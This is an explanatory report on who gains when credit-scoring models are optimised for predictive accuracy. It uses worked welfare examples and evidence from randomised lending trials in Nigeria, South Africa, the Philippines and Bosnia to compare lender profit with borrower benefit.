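# Distributive effects of accuracy-optimised credit scoring: who gains when models predict default better

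## What does a credit score decide, and what counts as a gain for a borrower?

A credit score is a number that ranks people by their estimated chance of failing to repay a debt. US lenders use scores to decide whether to lend, how much and at what interest rate, and they judge statistical scoring models mainly by how well they predict default. Over the past twenty years or so, machine learning (software that fits flexible patterns to large sets of past records) has improved these predictions, but not every borrower is necessarily better off. A more accurate model could mostly benefit middle- and upper-income households, which tend to borrow more, or poorer applicants whom older scores ranked too low.

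Published research is mixed on who gains from more accurate credit scoring. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, found that Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers benefit less than White borrowers from more sophisticated default models. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, built a model that ranked young and low-income people more favourably than a widely used commercial score did. The claim that more accurate scoring is regressive is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it requires being clear about what a score does and what counts as a benefit.

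### One application from start to finish

Credit scores are calculated from records kept by three private companies, the credit bureaus. Lenders report the state of most consumer loans to the bureaus, whose files list each person's accounts, balances and late payments. The files don't include race, gender or marital status, and Albanesi and Vamossy explain that US law bars scoring companies from using those facts or a person's salary or occupation. Income affects a bureau score only indirectly, through the debts people take on and whether they pay them. According to the industry, payment history explains about 35% of the variation in scores and amounts owed about 30%. Length of history, new credit and the mix of accounts explain the rest.

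The Fair Isaac Corporation, which introduced the first credit score in 1958, and its competitors use proprietary formulas to turn a person's credit file into a number. The formulas are designed to predict whether the person will fall 90 or more days behind on any debt within the next eight quarters. The score only ranks people by risk. Someone with a 640 is a higher risk than someone with a 700, but the score doesn't give a probability of default, so a lender has to check how often people with similar scores defaulted in the past. In Albanesi and Vamossy's data, which run from 2004 to 2015, 22% of people in the "near-prime" band defaulted.

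The lender then compares the applicant's score with a cut-off, and any cut-off produces mistakes. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* describes four possible outcomes. A lender can approve someone who repays (a true positive) or someone who defaults (a false positive). It can refuse someone who would have defaulted (a true negative) or someone who would have repaid (a false negative). A stricter cut-off reduces false positives but increases false negatives. For creditworthy applicants, the relevant measure is the true positive rate, which *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) defines as the share of non-defaulters whom the model correctly identifies.

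The cut-off depends on how much a lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. The Philadelphia Fed assumes, as a simplification, that a lender needs four repaid loans to cover the loss on one default. A loan to someone with default probability p then breaks even when 1 − p = 4p, or p = 20%, and the lender refuses anyone above that. If the lender estimates a 22% chance of default for the applicant with the 640, it narrowly refuses them. That person is a marginal applicant, close enough to the cut-off that a different model could reverse the decision.

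Approval rates rise steeply with the score. The table shows 2024 figures for general-purpose US credit cards from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2025 report to Congress, *The Consumer Credit Card Market*. The approval rates come from eight large card companies. The costs come from a wider group and cover only accounts that carry a balance from month to month.

| Score band | Applications approved | Interest and fees per year, as a share of the balance |
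|---|---|---|
| Superprime (800 and above) | 84% | 13% |
| Prime plus (720–799) | 75% | 19% |
| Prime (660–719) | 57% | 23% |
| Near-prime (620–659) | 31% | 28% |
| Subprime (580–619) | 13% (with deep subprime) | 32% |
| Deep subprime (579 and below) | 13% (with subprime) | 36% |

Lenders consider more than the score. The CFPB's *What is risk-based pricing?* lists employment status, income and outstanding debts among the things they weigh, and card companies must consider whether an applicant can afford the minimum payment. So income affects the lender's decision even though the law keeps it out of the bureau score.

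A credit score can also affect an approved applicant's interest rate and credit limit. Under risk-based pricing, lenders charge more to people who are less likely to repay. The CFPB reports that the average annual rate on new general-purpose credit card accounts in 2024 was 30.0% for people scoring under 620 and 25.8% for those scoring 760 or above. Limits differed far more, at about $2,500 for a new near-prime cardholder and $12,000 for a superprime one. Store cards often charge everyone the same rate, so a better score may get a borrower approved without making the borrowing cheaper. Lenders also use scores to raise or lower limits and change rates after an account opens, according to the CFPB's *The impact of differences between consumer- and creditor-purchased credit scores*.

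### What "optimised for accuracy" means

Commercial scoring companies publish little about how they build their models, but Albanesi and Vamossy describe their own procedure in full. They took one quarter's credit files, with 79 facts about each person, and matched them to records of who fell 90 days behind over the following eight quarters. They used 80% of the files to fit the model and 20% to tune its settings. They then tested it on files from eight quarters later, so a model fitted on the second quarter of 2006 made predictions for the second quarter of 2008. Without that delay, the model would have relied on outcomes no lender could yet have known.

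A lender optimises for accuracy at two points. One is when fitting a model, as software adjusts it to make its errors on past loans as small as possible. A common penalty for these errors is log loss. If a borrower defaults, a model that gave them a 10% chance of default incurs a penalty of 2.30, while a model that gave them a 50% chance incurs 0.69. The standard version counts each person equally, whatever they earn, and takes no account of how much the loan benefited them.

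A lender choosing between finished models usually picks the one with the highest AUC (area under the curve) on records not used to fit them. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. For example, a model might have given default chances of 40% and 15% to two borrowers who defaulted, and 20%, 10% and 5% to three who repaid. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The model ranks five correctly and gets only the 15% and 20% pair wrong, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Albanesi and Vamossy's model averaged about 0.91, against about 0.85 for the commercial score. They also found that the commercial score places many people in the wrong risk band.

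AUC averages performance over every possible cut-off, but a lender uses only one or a few. *The Financing of Debt Relief* (2026) studies companies that manage loans in arrears and can afford to help only some of the borrowers. In one of its examples, two scores have AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70. For a company able to fund 7.2% of its cases, the score with the lower AUC is worth two-thirds more. So a higher AUC does not guarantee better decisions about applicants near a lender's cut-off.

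Lenders observe repayment only on the loans they make, so they have no outcomes for the applicants they reject. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, partly filled this gap for US mortgages by checking whether rejected applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

### Predicting default and predicting profit

Lenders aim for profit rather than accuracy. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) calculates profit simply as interest earned on repaid loans minus losses on defaulted ones. For a loan of size L at interest rate r, if the borrower defaults with probability p and the lender then loses a fraction d of the loan, expected profit is (1 − p) × r × L − p × d × L.

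That formula includes loan size, but a default prediction does not. Suppose the rate is 12% and the lender loses half the loan when a borrower defaults. An applicant for $2,000 with a 4% chance of default is worth about $190 to the lender, while an applicant for $20,000 with an 8% chance is worth about $1,410. An accuracy-optimised model ranks the first applicant higher, and a profit-targeted model ranks the second higher. *Mindsets and Management* (2025), a study of gender and access to finance, suggests that scoring customers by their lifetime value to the lender may favour men, possibly because men tend to have higher incomes and take larger loans. The study does not measure this effect.

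Many lenders combine a model that predicts default with a profit rule that uses its predictions. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) examines an online lending platform that estimates each applicant's expected loss, then sets the interest rate to reach a target return that rises with that loss. Findings about who gains under such a system therefore partly reflect the profit rule.

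### Accuracy, approvals, price and gain

Debates about fair credit scoring often fail to distinguish between how accurate a model is for a group, how many people in the group are approved, what they pay for credit, and how much better off they end up. These measures can move in opposite directions.

Whether a more accurate score helps a group get loans depends on which side of the lender's cut-off the group started. For example, an old score might give 100 applicants the same 15% chance of default, and a lender with a 20% cut-off would approve them all. If a better model separates them into 60 with a 5% chance and 40 with a 30% chance, AUC within the group rises from 0.50 to about 0.74, but approvals fall from 100 to 60. Of the 40 people newly refused, 28 would have repaid. Another 100 applicants might all score 25% under the old model, so the lender would refuse them all. If the better model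 splits them into 50 at 10% and 50 at 40%, AUC within the group rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and approvals rise from none to 50.

Better accuracy for everyone can also leave the gap between groups unchanged. Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used score was 7% to 9% less accurate, measured by AUC, at predicting default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. The Philadelphia Fed compared applicants from low- and moderate-income (LMI) areas, meaning neighbourhoods where median family income is below 80% of the surrounding area's median, with applicants from elsewhere. More advanced models improved predictions for both groups but did not close the gap. At any single cut-off, creditworthy applicants from LMI areas were still less likely to get a loan than those from elsewhere.

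A group can gain on price when a model underestimates its risk. Coots and colleagues studied about 79,000 three-year loans that the platform made in 2019. The lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The researchers' own model, fitted to the platform's data without race or gender, underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Black borrowers were paying less than their risk implied, and women were paying more. A more accurate model would presumably have raised the price for Black borrowers.

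The borrower's gain is the hardest of the four to observe. It is how much better off a person is because a lender grants a loan or makes it cheaper, net of any harm from the debt. Approvals are a poor measure of this gain because they include false positives, borrowers who are approved but then default. The Philadelphia Fed points out that a borrower who defaults may face aggressive collection, court action and a lower score that makes the next loan harder to get. Some of these borrowers would have been better off if the lender had refused them.

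### Two meanings of a regressive gain

A gain is regressive when it is larger for people with higher incomes, measured either in dollars or as a share of income. Suppose a new model cuts interest rates by 1.5 percentage points for two households. One earns $30,000 a year, owes $10,000 and saves $150 a year. The other earns $150,000, owes $40,000 and saves $600. The gain is regressive in dollars, since the richer household saves four times as much. It is mildly progressive as a share of income, since the poorer household saves 0.5% of its income and the richer one 0.4%. The richer household would have to save more than $750 a year for the gain to be regressive by both measures.

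Both households got the same rate cut, so the difference in dollars comes entirely from how much they owe. Where richer people borrow more, most of the benefit can go to them even if a model gives everyone the same rate cut. The claim that they gain more in proportion to income is much stronger. It needs evidence that they got bigger rate cuts or better access to credit, or that their debts are larger relative to their income.

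### Race and neighbourhood as stand-ins for income

Much of the evidence compares racial groups or neighbourhoods, because few datasets join credit files to individual incomes. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the few that do, which links credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. Average scores rise with parental income, from 630 for people whose parents were in the bottom fifth to 740 for those whose parents were in the top fifth. But race is a poor substitute for income, because Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income have about the same average score as White people whose parents were at the 25th.

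Differences in current income explain only a small part of the racial gap in serious delinquency. By age 30, 73% of Black people in the data had a recent payment 90 or more days late, compared with 36% of White people. The two groups differ by about 16 points in average income rank, and each additional point is associated with a delinquency rate 0.35 percentage points lower. By this simple calculation, income accounts for roughly 5.5 points of the 37-point gap. With detailed controls for both income and wealth, Bakker and colleagues estimate that these factors explain at most 10% to 35% of the gaps by race, parental income and home town. A model that widens a racial gap might therefore have little effect on the gap between rich and poor, and vice versa.

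Neighbourhood data can also hide differences between individuals. VantageScore Solutions, which produces a major credit score, used the racial make-up of ZIP codes in place of each person's race and reported no racial bias in its score. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced it mainly to the ZIP-code method. Using individual records, they found that among people aged 35 to 42 with the same score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell seriously behind on payments within four years. Studies of low- and moderate-income areas carry a similar risk, since some well-paid people live in those areas and many poor people live outside them.

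## Why does predicting repayment well not decide who benefits?

A lender that chooses its model by accuracy treats every correct prediction as equally valuable, but one borrower can gain a great deal from a correct prediction and another hardly anything. The most accurate model is sure to be the best one for borrowers as a whole only if they all gain the same amount from a correct prediction.

### Accuracy as a hidden choice about whose gains count

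Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, write the benefit to a population as

W(h) = E[v · 1{h(x) = y}]

Here x is what the lender knows about an applicant, such as the contents of a credit file, and y is whether the applicant would repay or default. The model h turns x into a prediction, h(x). The term 1{h(x) = y} equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. The value v is what a correct prediction is worth to the applicant, and E is the average over all applicants. If v is 1 for everyone, W(h) is the share of applicants the model predicts correctly, which is its accuracy.

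Suppose a correct prediction is worth $400 to each of 20 applicants and $50 to each of another 80. One model is right about all 80 but only 10 of the 20, so its accuracy is 90% and W is $80 per person. Another is right about all 20 but only 65 of the 80, which lowers accuracy to 85% but raises W to $112.50. Choosing by AUC wouldn't solve the problem, since AUC gives every pair of defaulter and repayer the same weight.

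In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that maximising accuracy means adopting a social welfare function (a rule for adding up people's gains into one total), whether or not one intends to. Their general version includes a weight w, a value judgement that a policymaker could set higher for low-income people, and a term v, which is a fact about the person. Maximising accuracy sets both to 1.

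Sadi and colleagues state that maximising accuracy can give arbitrarily bad welfare, but their example shows a much smaller loss. In credit terms, a third of applicants clearly default, a third clearly repay, and half of the middle third repay, but the model can't tell which half. Approving everyone in the middle third is as accurate as refusing them all. If a correct prediction is worth 3 to a repayer and 1 to a defaulter, the average benefit is 1.83 when the middle third is approved and 1.50 when it is refused, so refusing loses 18%. Even with far more unequal values, the loss in this example stays below a third.

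The most accurate model can still produce only a small share of the possible benefit to applicants. Suppose 100 applicants have identical credit files, and 51 would default while 49 would repay. The most accurate model refuses them all and is right 51 times. If a correct refusal is worth $1 to each defaulter and a correct approval is worth $1,000 to each repayer, refusing everyone produces $51 of benefit and approving everyone produces $49,000. As the value of a correct approval rises, the accurate model's share of the possible benefit approaches zero.

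The paper's experiments found smaller effects. They used survey records for about 44,000 people in New Jersey to predict whether each earned over $50,000, with values of v that the researchers made up. When v depended on hours worked, training for welfare instead of accuracy raised welfare by up to 5% and reduced accuracy only slightly. When v depended on the outcome itself, welfare rose by as much as 23% and accuracy fell by as much as 21%. The experiments didn't involve loans, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is in credit.

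A lender that wanted to maximise W would have to find out v, which applicants have a reason to exaggerate. Sadi and colleagues propose an auction among the people whose records train the model. They prove that a higher bid never makes the bidder's prediction worse, and that a suitable payment rule then makes honest bidding everyone's best strategy. For a broad class of linear models, expected total payments stay below a fixed limit however large the training set grows. But they warn that some people couldn't afford to bid what a correct prediction is worth to them. That would be a serious flaw in a credit market, where many applicants are short of money.

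The formula also fits lending imperfectly because it assumes that people always do better when the model is right about them, yet someone who is going to default may still want the loan. Rosenfeld and Xu describe an alternative in which a person gains v from a favourable decision, correct or not, and the total a bank can lend is limited. A prediction error then hurts other borrowers by using up money that could have gone to them.

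### Why the gains may go to the middle and the top

Richer people do not necessarily gain more. If poor applicants had the highest v and were the easiest to predict, accuracy would benefit them. However, three features of lending make the opposite result plausible.

A new model changes an approval decision only when it moves an applicant's estimated risk across the lender's cutoff. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) uses the example of a lender that accepts borrowers with up to a 10% chance of serious delinquency. Suppose a better model lowers the estimate for one applicant from 11% to 9% and for another from 40% to 30%. The first applicant now gets the loan, while the second is still refused despite the larger correction.

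Rules meant to help disadvantaged groups have the same limit. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) simulated lending with about 301,500 US credit scores from 2003 and capped the difference in acceptance rates between groups. The cap affected only people whose scores fell within a bounded range around the profit-maximising cut-off.

If the poorest applicants are mostly far below the cut-off, people somewhat better off will get most of the new approvals. As a rough guide to the numbers, the Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) counts 38 million US adults as near prime, 63 million as subprime, 25 million with thin files and 7 million with no credit record. These are bands of credit risk, not income, and lenders' cut-offs differ, so the figures can't show how many poor people are too far below the cut-off to gain approval. Someone with a thin file may also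 be a good risk whose score a better model would raise a lot.

Loan size also affects who benefits, because an equal rate cut saves more dollars for people who owe more. Bakker and colleagues found that groups with lower scores have smaller balances, even though they make more credit inquiries and use more of their card limits. Because scores rise with parental income, this suggests that the larger savings would go to people from richer families.

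Cheaper credit card borrowing would reach middle-income people most often. According to the Federal Reserve's *Credit* (2026), a report on its annual household survey, 44% of adults with family incomes of $50,000 to $99,999 carried a card balance at some point in the past year. The share was 36% among those with $100,000 or more and 24% among those with less than $25,000, many of whom have no card. But cardholders who were "finding it difficult to get by" owed $9,265 on average, against $6,307 for those "living comfortably". Financial strain isn't the same as low income, but these figures suggest that comfortable households don't always owe more.

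Third, the training objective does not include how a loan affects the borrower. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they receive extra help. The model can identify the students whom help is likely to benefit in the exam without any information about how much passing would improve their lives. Likewise, a default model gives the same score to two applicants with a 95% chance of repaying, even if one wants to replace a pawn loan and the other wants a better television.

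Poorer borrowers are more likely to be replacing expensive credit. In the Federal Reserve survey, 13% of adults with family incomes under $25,000 had used a payday, pawn, auto title or tax refund anticipation loan in the past year, compared with 2% of those with $100,000 or more. An ordinary loan could save someone who would otherwise use one of these products a lot of money. However, the survey doesn't measure that saving, and most low-income adults had not used these products.

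### An example with three income bands

Suppose 300 people apply for a one-year loan of $1,000 at 9% interest. There are 100 in each of three income bands, and the chance of repaying is 0.88 in the low band, 0.93 in the middle and 0.97 in the high band. The lender earns $90 if a borrower repays and loses the full $1,000 if not. Leaving aside the lender's other costs, expected profit at repayment chance p is

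90p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,090p − 1,000

The lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 1,000/1,090, or about 0.917, so it would not lend to the low band. The table also lists an assumed average benefit per borrower, net of any harm from default, and then lists the same benefits in reverse order.

| Income band | Chance of repaying | Lender's profit per loan | Benefit per borrower | Benefit per borrower, reversed |
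|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.88 | −$40.80 | $400 | $100 |
| Middle | 0.93 | $13.70 | $250 | $250 |
| High | 0.97 | $57.30 | $100 | $400 |

Here is what happens in total if the lender refuses the low band, and if it lends to everyone:

| | Middle and high bands only | All three bands |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's profit | $7,100 | $3,020 |
| Borrowers' benefit | $35,000 | $75,000 |
| Borrowers' benefit, reversed | $65,000 | $75,000 |

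With the first set of benefits, refusing the low band saves the lender $4,080 but costs borrowers $40,000, more than half of the possible benefit. This happens even though the lender's estimate of the repayment chance is exactly right for each band. With the benefits reversed, borrowers still get 87% of the possible benefit when the lender lends only to the middle and high bands. The predictions, cut-off and profits are the same in both cases. How much borrowers lose from the lender's choice therefore depends on who gains most from a loan, which experiments that grant loans at random can help to measure.

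The result also depends on the interest rate being fixed. At about 13.6%, the lender would break even on the low band. Borrowers there would pay an average of $40.80 more and, in the first version, still come out about $359 ahead, assuming the higher rate doesn't cause more defaults. Where lenders can set prices by risk, poorer applicants may get the loan but keep less of the gain.

Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, start with a model's loan decisions and ask how much weight a planner would have to give each person's welfare for those decisions to be the best possible. The planner can make only as many loans as the model approves, which is 200 in the three-band example. A loan there brings a gain of $100 in the high-income band and $400 in the low-income band, so the planner would have to count each dollar gained by a high-income person at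 least four times as much as a dollar gained by a low-income person.

Hu and Chen's theorem gives the weights on applicants' welfare that would justify the decisions of a linear classifier, which separates good risks from bad with a straight boundary. Each applicant's weight is f(h) × k/Δu, where f(h) rises with the applicant's score, k is a constant and Δu is how much the loan improves that person's welfare. If Δu is the same at every income, the weights needn't depend on income. If Δu falls as income rises, because extra money matters less to richer people, the weights have to rise with income. Hu and Chen assume this decline rather than measure it. The weights also don't describe what any lender believes.

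Rosenfeld and Xu discuss the view that more data and better methods will eventually overcome conflicts like this one, and they reply that scarcity will remain. Better prediction could still increase approvals, though. A perfect model would find the 88 people in the low band who would repay, and the lender would earn $90 on each. Even a modest improvement that split the band into 50 people with a 0.95 chance of repaying and 50 with a 0.81 chance would get the first 50 approved, at an expected profit of $35.50 each.

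Rosenfeld and Xu also consider the argument for separating prediction from policy, so that the lender estimates default as well as it can and someone else decides how to share out credit. They expect this to be insufficient, but it would work in the three-band example, where a subsidy of $40.80 per loan would bring in the low band without any change to the model. Other researchers build the borrower's benefit into the score alongside profit.

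### When a refusal protects the borrower

Default can leave a borrower worse off, so a model that predicts repayment also protects some of the people it turns away. The $400 average benefit in the low band could combine a $500 gain for each of the 88 people who repay with a loss of about $333 for each of the 12 who default. If repaying brought a gain of only $100 and defaulting a loss of $1,000, the average would be −$32, and refusing loans to the whole band would be better for the lender and, on average, for the borrowers.

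Poorer borrowers do fall behind more often. In the Federal Reserve survey, 40% of "buy now, pay later" users with family incomes under $25,000 had paid late, compared with 11% of those with $100,000 or more. These plans split a purchase into a few instalments, usually without interest, but 64% of all late payers reported an extra charge. Even small debts often cause trouble for poorer people, though these figures don't show whether the borrowers would have been better off without them.

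A missed payment may also lower a borrower's credit score for years. Bakker and colleagues found that delinquencies in early adulthood are the main source of the gaps in credit scores between groups, and that low scores tend to last. When they ranked people aged 23 to 30 by their 2008 scores, the second-lowest fifth was 134 points below the second-highest. In 2020 the gap was still 122 points. Some of that persistence presumably reflects continuing money problems rather than the early delinquencies themselves.

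This protection depends on the lender's cut-off, which the lender sets according to its own losses. For a borrower who gains g by repaying and loses d by defaulting, a loan is worth having on average only if the chance of repaying is above d/(g + d). With a gain of $100 and a loss of $1,000, that threshold is 0.909, close to the lender's 0.917. With a gain of $500, it falls to 0.667, and the lender refuses many people whom the loan would help. The lender can also approve loans that leave borrowers worse off on average. If it can recover $800 of the $1,000 by selling the borrower's car, its break-even chance of repayment falls to 0.69. It would then approve someone with a 0.75 chance of repaying and expect to make $17.50, while a borrower with that chance, $100 to gain and $1,000 to lose would be $175 worse off on average.

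## Do the borrowers most likely to repay gain most from a loan?

The borrowers most likely to repay don't necessarily gain most from a loan, although the evidence is thin. In a Nigerian trial, small loans improved the wellbeing of people the lender would normally have refused as bad risks. Similar trials in other countries had mixed results. None of these trials measured how much the safest borrowers gain, because no lender refused them at random. The evidence on who gets loans is clearer. In two of three countries, lenders that picked only the most profitable applicants would have excluded more poor people.

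### Why the approvals have to be random

A lender's records show who repaid, but not how a borrower would have fared without the loan. If a lender approves applicants at random, the average benefit of approval at credit score s is

τ(s) = E[Y | approved, s] − E[Y | refused, s]

Here Y is an outcome such as income or wellbeing, averaged over applicants with score s. If the applicants most likely to repay gain most from a loan, τ(s) rises with s.

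Comparing borrowers with refused applicants is misleading when the lender chooses whom to approve. Suppose borrowers' incomes rise by 10% in a year and refused applicants' incomes rise by 2%. The loans may have caused the difference, or the lender may have picked people with steadier jobs, whose incomes would have grown faster anyway. The bias can also make loans look worse than they are. Karlan and Zinman (2007) point out in *Expanding Credit Access* that some people borrow because they expect trouble ahead. When approval is random, the two groups differ only by chance before any loans are made.

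Lenders have their own reason to run such trials, since random approvals show whether their rules turn away profitable customers. The South African lender in Karlan and Zinman's trial took part because its managers thought branch staff were too strict.

### Small phone loans in Nigeria

For *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) worked with a Nigerian company that lends through a smartphone app and bases credit scores on how people use their phones. Its loans were usually due after 28 days and cost 15% to 22% a month. The company charged no late fee, but it barred defaulters from borrowing again.

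Between August 2019 and February 2020, the company entered 46,937 new applicants into the trial. It approved half of them automatically, whatever their score, unless it suspected fraud. The other half had to score above the usual cut-off. The company also set a random limit on each approved applicant's first loan, between about $3 and $36. About three months later, the researchers interviewed applicants by phone, and their analysis covers 1,618 of them. These applicants' first loans averaged $15, and their total borrowing averaged $56. Of those who borrowed, 23% defaulted at least once.

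The working paper *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) reports that, among people below the cut-off, automatic approval raised borrowing from the company by about $30 and reduced borrowing from friends and family. Approval also raised an index of wellbeing by 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary). The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 0.07 to 0.49. The index combines life satisfaction with a nine-question screen for depression, and most of the improvement came from the depression questions.

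Automatic approval had no significant effect on income, spending, savings, financial health, ability to cope with shocks or women's economic empowerment. Björkegren and colleagues rule out large effects on these measures in either direction, but small ones remain possible. They contrast their result on shocks with an earlier study in Kenya, where people just above a digital lender's cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely than those just below it to cut back on expenses after a shock. The Kenyan borrowers had held their accounts for at least 18 months, so three months may have been too short to see this benefit in Nigeria.

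The gain in wellbeing is surprisingly large for such small loans. Björkegren and colleagues cite a review in which cash transfers averaging $956, adjusted for local prices, improved mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations. The Nigerian applicants borrowed an extra $86 in the same units. Timing may partly explain the large gain, because applicants asked for money when they needed it, often for everyday expenses, medical bills or rent. But borrowers still had 46% of the credit left to repay when the researchers interviewed them, so the survey may have measured their relief before they had borne the full cost of the loans.

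The sample is another weakness. The analysis covers only 3.4% of the people in the trial, because few agreed to an interview and the researchers excluded anyone without a credit score. That exclusion removed 31% of those interviewed in the automatic-approval group and 13% in the other group. The remaining groups looked similar in characteristics such as age and education, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for uneven response rates, but the groups may still differ in ways the survey didn't record.

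### Wellbeing gains by credit score

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) later used the same 1,618 people to estimate profit and wellbeing gains at each credit score. It used a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each group customers with similar scores. Profit was the amount a customer repaid minus the amount borrowed.

Expected profit rose with the score, from losses on the lowest-scoring customers to gains on the highest. Clear improvements in wellbeing occurred mostly among people with the lowest scores. Taken at face value, this means that the customers expected to be least profitable for the lender gained most from borrowing. The paper also estimates how much profit a lender would give up to raise wellbeing.

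However, the trial can't show that people with high scores gain less from a loan. The company approved applicants above the cut-off in both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't measure how much these applicants gain. Automatic approval changed their wellbeing by only −0.01 standard deviations, as one would expect if it didn't affect their access to credit. The effect would be just as small even if they gained more from a loan than anyone else.

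Below the cut-off the comparison is fair, and the estimated gain was again larger at lower scores. The gain was 0.44 standard deviations at a score of zero, on the company's scale from 0 to 1, and fell by about 0.02 for every 0.01 increase in the score. But the confidence interval for that slope includes zero, so the gain may not fall as the score rises. Björkegren and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance and describe it as speculative.

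The random loan limits applied to everyone the company approved, so they do provide some evidence about people with high scores. Moving from the lowest limit to the highest raised wellbeing by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A larger loan therefore did little for people who could already borrow, at least within three months, though they might still have been much worse off with no loan.

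The Nigerian trial is good evidence that a lender's cut-off can exclude people who would benefit from a loan, but weak evidence that they would benefit more than the people the lender accepts.

### Lending only to the most profitable third

*Profits and Social Impacts* (Athey, Fava and colleagues, 2026) uses data from three older trials, in South Africa, the Philippines, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, to examine who would get loans if lenders used machine learning to maximise profit. Karlan and Zinman ran the South African trial and later the Philippine trial, and they describe the latter in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (2011). *Microfinance at the margin* (Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues, 2012) reports the Bosnian trial. All three lenders randomised approval among marginal applicants.

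| | South Africa | Philippines | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 787 | 1,601 | 1,198 |
| Chance of selection for a loan | 25% or 50%, depending on score | 60% or 85%, depending on score | About 50% |
| Usual length of loan | 4 months | 13 weeks | About 11 months |
| Annual interest rate | 200% | About 60%, including fees | 22% |
| Follow-up survey | After 6–12 months | After 11–22 months | After 14 months |

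The original results differed by country. In South Africa, applicants selected for a loan were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work at the follow-up and 6 points less likely to have gone hungry recently, although their mental health appeared to get worse. Loan officers made the loan in only 53% of these cases, so the average effect of receiving a loan was probably about twice as large. In the Philippines, selected business owners ended up with fewer employees and slightly lower wellbeing. In Bosnia, the loans increased business activity but not household income, and less-educated households cut their consumption.

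Athey and colleagues trained models to predict the profit on each loan from what the lender knew about the applicant. They then calculated what would have happened if each lender had approved only the third of applicants with the highest predicted profit. According to *Profits and social impacts*, Altiorem's summary of the study, this would have raised the average profit margin by 7.4 percentage points in South Africa and 8.6 in the Philippines, but in Bosnia the models couldn't reliably predict which applicants would be most profitable.

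The more profitable policy would have excluded more women, less-educated people and lower-income households. To see how much of the profit gain depended on these exclusions, the researchers tested an income-balanced policy. They divided applicants into five equal groups by income and selected the most profitable third of each.

For example, suppose a lender has 300 applicants, 60 in each income fifth, and can make 100 loans. If it chooses the most profitable applicants, it might lend to 10 people in the poorest fifth and 30 in the richest. Under the income-balanced policy, it lends to 20 in every fifth. The lender still uses the model to choose among people with similar incomes, but it can't shift loans from poorer groups to richer ones.

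| Rise in average profit margin, in percentage points | South Africa | Philippines | All three countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable third of all applicants | 7.4 | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| Most profitable third within each income fifth | 3.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of the gain lost | 51% | 36% | 48% |

About half of the profit gain in South Africa came from changing how many loans went to each income group, and the rest came from choosing more profitable borrowers within each group. In the Philippines, the model kept nearly two-thirds of its profit gain when the income mix of borrowers stayed the same. Better prediction made poorer people less likely to get a loan in both countries, but much of the lender's gain did not depend on this.

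Bosnia is an exception. When a model can't predict which marginal applicants will be profitable, a lender has no good commercial reason to use it to favour richer applicants. The trial also took place during the 2008–09 financial crisis, when several Bosnian microlenders saw more late payments and defaults, so the result may reflect unusual conditions.

### Would a default model choose the same people?

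Athey and colleagues ranked applicants by profit rather than by chance of default. In South Africa, the two rankings would probably have been similar, because 98% of the trial's borrowers received the same standard four-month loan, which required a borrower of 1,000 rand to repay 1,470. With the rate and term fixed, the profit on each rand lent depended mostly on how much the borrower repaid.

The rankings could differ more in the Philippines, where loans ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 pesos. Visiting an applicant's home or business costs about the same whatever the size of the loan, so if a profit measure includes such costs, small loans look less profitable even when borrowers repay reliably. A profit-targeted model could then exclude some poorer applicants whom an accuracy-optimised model would accept. The trials suggest that an accuracy-optimised model could also favour richer applicants,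 but they don't test one.

In the South African trial, Karlan and Zinman found that 71.5% of marginal borrowers repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of new borrowers approved in the normal way. The marginal loans were substantially less profitable, though the lender still seemed to make money on them. Marginal borrowers benefited on average, so the lender's normal rules were excluding people who could gain from a loan. As in Nigeria, the trial had no comparison group of ordinary applicants whom the lender had refused, so nobody knows whether ordinary borrowers gained more than the marginal ones.

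### Do profitable borrowers benefit more?

Athey and colleagues also estimated how lending to the most profitable third would affect borrowers' incomes. According to Altiorem, the estimates were a rise of 18% in South Africa and 47% in the Philippines. These estimates are too uncertain to show that a lender can raise its profits and help borrowers more at the same time. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly a 43% fall to a 79% rise in South Africa, and from a 26% fall to a 120% rise in the Philippines.

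It is hard to estimate how a loan's effect differs between borrowers when even the average effect is unclear. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, compares seven microcredit trials, including those in Bosnia and the Philippines, and none found a statistically significant effect on household income. Lenders can measure repayment from their own accounts, but they need surveys and a comparison group to measure benefit. They will therefore probably get better at predicting profit before they get better at predicting who will gain.

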